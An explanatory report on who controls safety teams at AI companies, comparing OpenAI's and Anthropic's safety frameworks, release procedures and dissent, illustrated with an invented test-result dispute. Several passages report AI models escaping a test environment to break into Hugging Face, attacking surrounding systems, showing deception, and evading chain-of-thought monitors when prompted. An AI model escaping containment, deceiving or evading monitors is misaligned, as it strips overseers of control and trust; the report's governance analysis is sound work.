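# Who controls AI safety teams inside AI companies: standards, careers and dissent

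## What safety teams do and who has power over them

Companies that develop large AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have safety teams, meaning employees whose main job is to assess or reduce the risks of their own company's models. Team members test models before release, build protections against misuse and write the safety reports that the company publishes. As with its other employees, the company hires them, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also earns its money from the models they assess.

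The larger developers have written rules for this work in a safety framework, a company policy on which model capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework still leaves much to the judgment of the people who interpret it and apply it to a particular model, usually with a launch date approaching.

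### The kinds of safety work

At least five kinds of work are called safety, and they differ in how much they require employees to judge what their colleagues have built.

Alignment research aims to make models do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Most of it is ordinary research, in which someone devises a training method or a way of reading a model's internal workings and colleagues decide whether to adopt it. Dangerous-capability testers measure what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, for example in hacking or making biological weapons. They often switch off the model's protections first to see what it can do without them. Their position is more awkward because a bad result means telling a colleague that the product isn't ready. Some alignment staff do similar work when they examine a finished model for signs of deception.

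Safeguards staff build protections such as filters, monitoring and access limits. When they have to state that a product's protections are strong enough, they are partly judging their own work. Policy staff draft the framework and the system cards (the public safety reports that accompany new models), so their judgement shapes the thresholds and wording. Incident responders start work after something has gone wrong, and an honest account of the failure may have to include who approved the release.

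One person can do several of these jobs. David Robinson belonged to OpenAI's Safety Systems team until he resigned around the start of October 2026, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. In his resignation essay, which the commentator Mowshowitz quotes at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson writes that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches, which told the public how models measured up to that standard.

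### How many people do it

The companies do not publish how many of their employees work on safety, and they declined to tell the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson when she asked. She turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of more than 11,000 employees. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) reported this estimate in March 2026, and Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, includes the method.

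Glass.ai made its estimate by crawling LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It counted people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are usually outsiders paid for each flaw they find. Including bug bounty participants in a count of full-time staff raises the estimate, while incomplete public profiles lower it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low, but none of them provided a better one.

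*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a narrower count from September 2025, gave much lower figures. It estimated the equivalent of 40 full-time technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A second list added ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic. The author used an AI search tool to help find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. He accepted a reader's objection that this method misses people who split their time between safety and other research.

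For Anthropic, one estimate is 40 and the other, from Glass.ai, is 119. Hiring in the six months between them probably explains only part of the gap. The 2025 analysis found that technical safety staff across the field were growing by 21% a year, which would add about four people to Anthropic's 40 in that time, though Anthropic was expanding fast and may well have hired faster than the field. Definitions must account for much of the rest, since the lower count covers technical research teams and the higher covers almost anyone whose job involves the safe use of AI. Headcounts also go out of date quickly because staff leave. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former OpenAI researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) had left.

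Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 materially understated the number of people whose day job is reducing risk. That may be true, but an engineer who works on safety inside a product team may well answer to the manager who has to ship the product. Spreading safety work across product teams can therefore raise the headcount while reducing the number of safety staff who don't report to someone responsible for the launch. Neither estimate shows how many employees can give a model an unfavourable assessment, which someone designing oversight would want to know.

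### One test result on its way to the board

Suppose a company's safety framework requires stronger protections before release if a model, with its existing protections switched off, can break into a simulated corporate network in at least 20% of attempts. A tester runs 40 attempts and the model succeeds in nine, or 22.5%. The launch is twelve days away, but the extra protections would take six weeks.

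The engineers who built the model go through the logs and find that two of the nine successes depended on a mistake in how the tester had set up the network. Without those two, the rate is 17.5% and the model passes. The tester argues that they should count, because real networks are full of mistakes and real attackers use them. Forty attempts are too few to settle the matter statistically. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 38% for nine successes and from about 9% to 32% for seven, so in both cases the true rate could be above or below the line.

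Whoever wrote the rule used the power to set the standard by choosing 20% and leaving open what counts as a success. Measurement can't replace that power. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, said at a 2024 workshop that people can measure risk, but safety is a level of risk they have agreed to accept (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). At the same workshop, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society added that power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. In the invented company, a vice-president who rules that the two disputed runs don't count has changed the standard, even though its wording stays the same.

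The result now goes up the reporting line. The tester's manager passes it to the head of safety, who takes it to an internal advisory group, which advises the chief executive. At OpenAI, this group is called the Safety Advisory Group, and it recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. The chief executive decides whether to release the model, which means letting people use it inside or outside the company. Everyone below him can give advice, but none of them can veto his decision. Advisers without a veto may start to give way well before the final meeting. Melissa Valentine of Stanford told the workshop about data scientists who had less authority than others on their team and had to compromise on methods they thought important. This is a single example from another setting, but it resembles the pressure on a tester to drop two runs.

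Some months later the tester's manager writes her annual assessment. Career control, meaning power over an employee's hiring, assessment, pay, promotion and dismissal, can change how people work even if it is never used against anyone. If colleagues believe that people who hold up launches get promoted more slowly, the next tester will look harder for reasons to discount a borderline run. Cristina Banks, of the University of California, Berkeley, described a related effect at the workshop. Rewarding workers for having no accidents, she said, can teach them not to report accidents. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team in the autumn of 2026. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, the company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, OpenAI was judging the conduct of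 people who worked to make its own models safe.

Finally the board meets. Its papers include a page on the launch, which gives the rate as 17.5%, below the threshold, and may or may not add that the tester disputes the figure and why. Her objection is dissent, which means stated disagreement with a safety decision or standard, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Managers can hear it or suppress it, and they can suppress it without malice if each of them shortens the summary a little. The dissenter may also silence herself. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed the usual reasons at the workshop, including oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. A harsher reason is fear of retaliation, which is harm to an employee's job or career because she raised a concern.

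What happened to the number depended on four powers: setting the standard, making the release decision, controlling careers, and hearing or suppressing dissent. Different people can hold these powers, but in the invented company the chief executive and the managers below him hold all four.

### The employer's conflict of interest

That matters more because the company that pays the tester also profits from the launch, so it gains more from an answer of 17.5% than from one of 22.5%.

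This conflict appears in the document that American law requires Anthropic to file before its planned sale of shares to the public. Anthropic submitted the document, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. It has 335 pages, and 93 of them list risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. CBS News put the company's expected value above $1 trillion and noted that this value depends on the continued spread of the technology that carries those risks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a check from outside management, helps choose the company's directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

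Safety staff face this conflict too. Pay at these companies usually includes a financial stake in the business, so a tester who delays a launch may lower the value of her own stake.

Executives can share their staff's worries and still feel unable to act on them alone. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on accounts from a dozen employees across the industry. Six said staff had urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards exist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The obstacles were OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share offerings, the fear that an agreement among competitors to slow down would break antitrust law, and the prospect of Chinese companies catching up.

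An unsafe release can also hurt the company through lawsuits and lost customers, and commercial interest doesn't always win. In Olson's March column, former employees complained that they had rarely seen a company hold back a model over safety concerns. On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Voice of Sikkim reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception. A few days later, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to Robinson's essay by telling Reuters that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. The cancellation supports that claim, but it is weaker evidence of the safety team's power, because executives who follow the team's advice once can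 still ignore it later.

### Why companies keep the final decision

There are respectable reasons for leaving the release decision with executives. Somebody has to answer for it. If a model causes harm, then courts, regulators and shareholders will look to the company and the people who run it, and it would be strange to hold those people responsible for a choice that a tester had taken out of their hands. (The argument assumes that they knew what the tester had found, and in the invented case this depends on what the managers in between chose to pass on.)

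Executives also see risks in delay that a tester may not. Waiting six weeks could leave customers on an older, less secure model or send them to a competitor with laxer tests. Some flaws also appear only in use. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Robinson's essay attacks the practice as trial and error with rising stakes. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended it in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, arguing that if further scaling now looks too dangerous, the company will have learned this from deploying its models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that he didn't object to gaining experience, only to shipping known flaws, which speeds up launches but not learning. The disputed test result would be a flaw of that sort, since the company knows about it twelve days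 before the launch.

Safety staff also make mistakes. In the example, the tester had caused the faulty network. Safety specialists disagree with one another, and not only over details, so a chief executive who wanted to defer to them would first have to choose which ones to follow. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who works there, agreed that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in the field. Mowshowitz thinks that even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for the systems now on the way.

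These arguments have merit, but they apply only to the release decision. Being accountable for a launch does not justify reinterpreting the threshold the week before, or controlling the career of the employee who ran the tests. Testers can make mistakes, but that seems a better reason to add a second tester than to let a manager choose which runs count.

Other occupations have long faced the question of how much of this an employer should control. Managerial control means that the employer decides what work people do, how they do it, and by what standard to judge it. Professional autonomy means that members of the occupation, instead of employers or customers, control how the work is done and judged. Sociologists have long argued over what entitles an occupation to that autonomy. The two can coexist in one job. A hospital may tell a doctor which clinic to run and on which days, but it should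 not tell her what diagnosis to write down. If it tries, she can point to a licensing body and a body of accepted practice. An AI safety tester has no licensing body, so her freedom to report 22.5% depends on her employer's arrangements and on whatever protection employment and whistleblower law gives her.

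## Writing the safety standard and controlling changes to it

The first of those arrangements is the rule itself, such as the 20% line in the invented case. Five powers determine where that line is set and what it means: drafting the rule, approving it so that it binds the staff, interpreting it when the facts are awkward, amending it, and granting exceptions. The vice-president used the power to interpret by excluding two runs. An amendment would move the line, say to 30%, while an exception would let this one model through and keep the line at 20%.

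The powers to grant exceptions to the standard, amend it and interpret it leave different records. After an exception, the file shows that the model failed and that a named person released it anyway. After an amendment, the old text can be compared with the new one. After a generous interpretation, the file shows only that the model passed. Because this is the hardest of the three for outsiders to check, a manager in a hurry has the most reason to prefer it.

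### Who holds the five powers

David Robinson says he was the lead drafter of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but he could not put it into force himself. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.

Drafters also borrow from other companies. In its footnotes, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with some of the criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and notes that its own internal reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share features such as conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy.

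Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The table compares both OpenAI documents with version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which applied from May 2025 until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

| Power | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic: RSP version 2.2 |
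|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Safety staff, by Robinson's account | Seven offices or groups may propose changes, including the SAG, the safety heads and the general counsel | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes |
| Approving | Chief executive or delegate, after the SAG's recommendation | No approver named | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Interpreting | SAG judges thresholds and safeguards; chief executive or delegate has the final decision | No single office named; SAG advises on whether risk is acceptable | RSO, with the chief executive on whether a model has crossed a threshold |
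| Amending | Same route as approval; review at least once a year | Legal function runs the process and determines which updates are required; two boards see material changes | Same route as approval |
| Granting exceptions | Company may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | No procedure set out | Company could lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |

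The SAG's specialists do most of the interpreting of the framework. The group approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to disaster, and settles doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. On everything else, it makes recommendations to the leadership. Those executives, who want the launch, choose the SAG's chair and appoint its members for one-year terms. They can also decide without the group.

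How much a standard leaves to interpretation depends on its wording. Under the Preparedness Framework, both test results and "holistic judgment" inform the finding that a model has crossed a threshold, and safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Companies have good reasons to word standards loosely. Tests can be faulty, as in the invented case, and a company that bound itself to a single score would give its engineers a reason to optimize for that score. But loose wording also shifts power from the people who wrote the standard to the people who apply it under a deadline.

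OpenAI's exception allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The public acknowledgment is a real constraint, but the SAG already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges safeguards in the ordinary way. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore lead the SAG to judge OpenAI's own safeguards sufficient without using the exception, in which case OpenAI need not announce anything.

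### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

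The April 2025 text amended an earlier version. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for what it means to minimise them sufficiently. The update also removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers, because OpenAI said those risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and gave safety drills a lower priority. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that the company had updated the framework, but said that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use) and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

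The text partly supports his claim. Under a footnote, when OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below the High threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. This is a defensible way to save effort when a company releases many variants. OpenAI's change log lists twelve key changes, including the removal of persuasion and the lower priority for drills, but not the treatment of fine-tuned models. Outsiders who rely on the log therefore learn only about the changes that OpenAI considers key.

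OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific regulatory obligations. On this account, the company needs both documents because the Preparedness Framework can change as the science develops and use OpenAI's own definitions, while a regulatory document has to follow statutory definitions.

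Not For Private Gain, a coalition that monitors whether OpenAI keeps to its charitable mission, rejects this account and calls the newer Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Breaching the newer framework can bring penalties under California law, so the coalition doubts OpenAI's commitment to provisions that appear only in the older one. It names four: stopping development at the Critical level, working with outside testers, giving the SAG responsibility for threat models and thresholds, and covering models that OpenAI uses only internally.

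The charge about stopping development is the best supported. The top cybersecurity tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the tier does not require it to stop developing the model. The difference over outside testers is smaller than the coalition suggests. The Frontier Governance Framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, but the older promise applies only if OpenAI deems the testing warranted and finds it available and feasible.

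In other respects the Frontier Governance Framework is the broader of the two. It covers risks from a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths. It also brings manipulation back as a category, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, however, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. OpenAI had to follow legislators' view of which harms matter. So "watered-down" fits what OpenAI must do about its most dangerous models, but not the range of harms it has to consider.

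OpenAI's legal function oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and determines which updates are required. This is sensible because the document has to satisfy two sets of laws, and the lawyers' list of things to consider includes new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. But lawyers usually ask whether the law requires a change, and a safety specialist may want a change that no law requires. The SAG can propose one, but it has no stated route of appeal if the lawyers decline. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI nonprofit's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company, but only "for oversight".

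### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy shows how the power to amend a policy can affect its central promise. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if a model in training reached a capability that called for stronger security than it had, the company would pause training until that security was in place. This promise was the best-known part of the policy and, apart from the exception in the table, didn't depend on what competitors did.

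Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and replaced the promise with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The presence of a less careful rival had previously been an exception for unusual circumstances, but the new version made it part of the ordinary rule.

Anthropic argues that pausing is a collective-action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all developers stopped but none gains by stopping alone. If one developer pauses to build protections while the others carry on, the least careful of them set the pace. The developer that paused also loses its place at the frontier, where it can study the most capable models and influence the rules. Suppose five companies contribute equally to some risk. If one stops, it removes at most a fifth of the risk,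 and less if its customers and researchers move to the other four.

This is a serious argument, but it applied equally when Anthropic first made the promise. A promise to pause had to withstand competitive pressure, so a version that gives way when competitors are close does little when it is most needed. It also leaves the company to decide how large a lead is significant. But a promise that management has decided not to keep is worse than none, because governments and employees may rely on it. Anthropic at least changed the text openly before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

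Anthropic also moved its threshold for AI research. In version 2.2, the lower of two thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 refers instead to systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, which is a much higher threshold. It has a separate threshold for models that have an opportunity to commit serious sabotage. There is a case for the change, since it is hard to say when a model has fully replaced a person, and the danger comes more from faster research than from replacing a junior employee. But as models get closer to doing a junior researcher's work, it becomes harder for outsiders to tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

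### When the rules change late or do not exist yet

Timing can make a reasonable amendment look suspicious. On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the company's ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against certain sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Few companies can stop a determined insider backed by a foreign state, so the old wording may have promised too much. But outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own explanation to judge whether it had changed the rule because the rule was wrong or because the model was ready.

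Aviation regulators have a partial answer. In the United States, a manufacturer seeking to certify a new airliner generally has to meet the standards in force on the date it applies. The Federal Aviation Administration writes special conditions for novel features that those standards don't cover. An AI company could adopt a version of the application-date rule on its own by agreeing that a stricter safety rule applies at once, but a looser one applies only to models whose testing has not yet begun. This would have few drawbacks in ordinary times. In the invented case, it would have prevented the vice-president from improving the result by amending the standard twelve days before launch, but not from improving it by interpreting the standard differently.

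The second half, writing conditions for something new before approving it, is harder, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. The Preparedness Framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High capability. For Critical capability, it requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards. OpenAI also stated in the framework that it expected to update the document again before any model reached that level. An early critique of the April 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

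Sixteen months later, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It was already dealing with a failure in July, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response to both. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended automatic monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the monitored activity. Staff were expected to stop an activity if they could not establish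 within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it was false.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios based its headline on that promise in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI released Astra before revising the framework. It restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

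Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising these measures at the moment of need, when the framework envisaged standards that already existed. It gives the company credit for recognising the problem and slowing down, but adds that a framework which changes after a serious incident isn't serving its purpose. It also points out that the text, by then 17 months old, had missed the yearly review that OpenAI had set for itself. (Strictly, OpenAI had undertaken to review the framework every year and only "potentially" to update it, so an unchanged text does not prove that no review took place.)

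OpenAI can reply that the framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards, but didn't require it to specify them in the framework itself, so a blog post could be enough. In August it also let some Astra training continue only where the work met the new security requirements. And it said that it "expected" to update the framework first, which is weaker than a promise. All of this may be correct, and it shows how much OpenAI could decide by interpretation when it had to apply the framework.

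The safeguards may also have been good. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber protections, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But because the standard came late, nobody outside the company can say what results the safeguards needed to achieve. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the September 1 announcement gave results without thresholds. A score of 91.5% would narrowly pass a 90% threshold, but if the company chose the threshold after seeing the result, readers can conclude only that Astra did better than Sol.

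Monitoring was among the main safeguards, and part of it works by reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged this acceptable because Astra was also less likely to break the rules. OpenAI may have been right, but a standard written a year earlier, when no launch depended on the answer, could have set how much loss of monitoring the company would accept and under what conditions.

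OpenAI has since described a more settled procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). The document introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Reviewing at each stage is better than a single check before launch, but because the document says "may", the company again decides which determinations the specialists see.

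Some late amendments clarify or add to a standard rather than loosen it. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of the capability levels that require its strictest measures, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Additional levels give a company more chances to act before a model reaches the most dangerous one, but also more definitions it can amend.

### When the law enforces a company's own words

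Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. New laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold the companies that wrote them to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. Each company, not the legislature, sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards in its framework, and the state can then hold the company to them. According to TensorFeed's summary, the law's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

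The European route is less direct. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show how it meets them. Signatories write a safety and security framework and commit to following it. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must draw up and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the code. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

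An early dispute in California showed how much depends on how a company's framework is interpreted. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and rated it High for cybersecurity. Six days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required for that rating, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). In one column of the framework's table, a High cyber rating calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. In the next column, OpenAI links the danger of a model escaping its controls to a further capability, long-range autonomy. A critic can therefore read the safeguards as required for every model with a High cyber rating, while a company can read them as required only if the model also has long-range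 autonomy.

Whoever is right in such a case, a company's lawyers will learn from it to avoid firm commitments. Suppose a company expects to use outside testers in nine launches out of ten. If it writes that it "will" use them, it commits one violation in ten launches, whereas writing "may" avoids any violation without changing what the company does. The more exactly a safety team describes good practice, the more grounds it gives the state to penalise the company, so the law rewards vague drafting unless it also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework less than four months after the Midas Project's allegation. The timing fits the coalition's suspicion, but it also fits OpenAI's explanation, since the company needed a document for both sets of rules anyway.

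A million-dollar penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size, which weakens the deterrent but also gives the company less reason to promise less. Legal duties have also restored manipulation and added the lower threshold for harm, both of which OpenAI had left out on its own. To preserve the stronger text, a legislature could require companies to explain why an internal safety policy contains commitments that their legal framework lacks.

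OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. In the invented case, where the launch was twelve days away, a company under this deadline could loosen a rule that morning, release the model under the new wording and have it in use for eighteen days before anyone outside learned of the change. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had promised to publish changes before they took effect.

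## Deciding whether a model may be trained or released

A standard can delay a launch only if someone has the authority to apply it when colleagues want to go ahead. In the invented case, the limit is a 20% success rate, and the model broke into a simulated network in nine of 40 attempts. That is over the limit, but if two disputed runs don't count, the total falls to seven, which is under it. The company's procedure determines who writes up that result, who reads it, who must agree to the launch and what happens if they disagree.

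### OpenAI's route from test to launch

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers before releasing it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, staff test a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools. They submit the scores to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how a reader interprets them. The Capabilities Report should include the dispute over the two runs, so the group should at least learn that somebody disputes the 17.5%.

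The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model and recommend no further action. The two disputed runs therefore determine whether it can clear the model on the test scores alone. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which supports the tester's argument.

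For a model over the threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these requests to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable, since the SAG could otherwise keep demanding tests, but an impatient executive could also quote it to resist a request.

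This process produces only a recommendation. Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes every final decision, including whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The leadership can decide without the SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But if the board reverses a release after launch, it can't undo what people have already done with the model.

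Some provisions make it harder to overrule the SAG quietly. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. For major launches, the company also promises to publish its reasons for releasing the model, but it doesn't promise to disclose whether the SAG agreed.

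The procedure covers training less thoroughly. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will assess a version from partway through training. Below the Critical level, the framework requires security controls for High-capability models, but it doesn't generally require a SAG recommendation before a training run starts.

### Anthropic's two approvals

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, the company's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a risk report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and comments, and together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision,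 the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

So the board normally learns of the decision after the executives have made it. However, the board and the LTBT must both approve the risk report if a "major role" in the decision is played by marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra check is useful here because a company worried about its rivals will find that argument especially persuasive. But the policy leaves judgement calls on its interpretation, including what counts as a "major role", to the RSO, one of the two executives whose approval is otherwise enough. Executives who wanted to avoid the extra approvals could rely on the strength of their own safeguards instead, and the directors would find out when they received the approved report.

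Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each model. Between reports, the main check is the RSO's ongoing duty to approve development and deployment decisions based on risk assessments. Few procedures require executives to revisit a decision that turned out well, but when Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable given anything learned since.

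Outside review, when it takes place, comes even later. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the RSO have usually decided by then. Anthropic says it may later require the outside review to finish before the board's review.

Approving these decisions is one of the RSO's listed duties, so a refusal should stop a launch. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two executives, which leaves it unclear whether the RSO can really block one. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or who can remove him. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. As a co-founder, he is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but he also has more to gain than most from the company's success.

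### Councils at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and a governance body has to approve the plan. The company gave as examples its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework left open which council decides in a given case, by what majority, and whether the chief executive can overrule it, so a council's approval may not be a stronger check than advice to one executive.

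Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Under Microsoft's 2025 safety framework, the executives in charge of its AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

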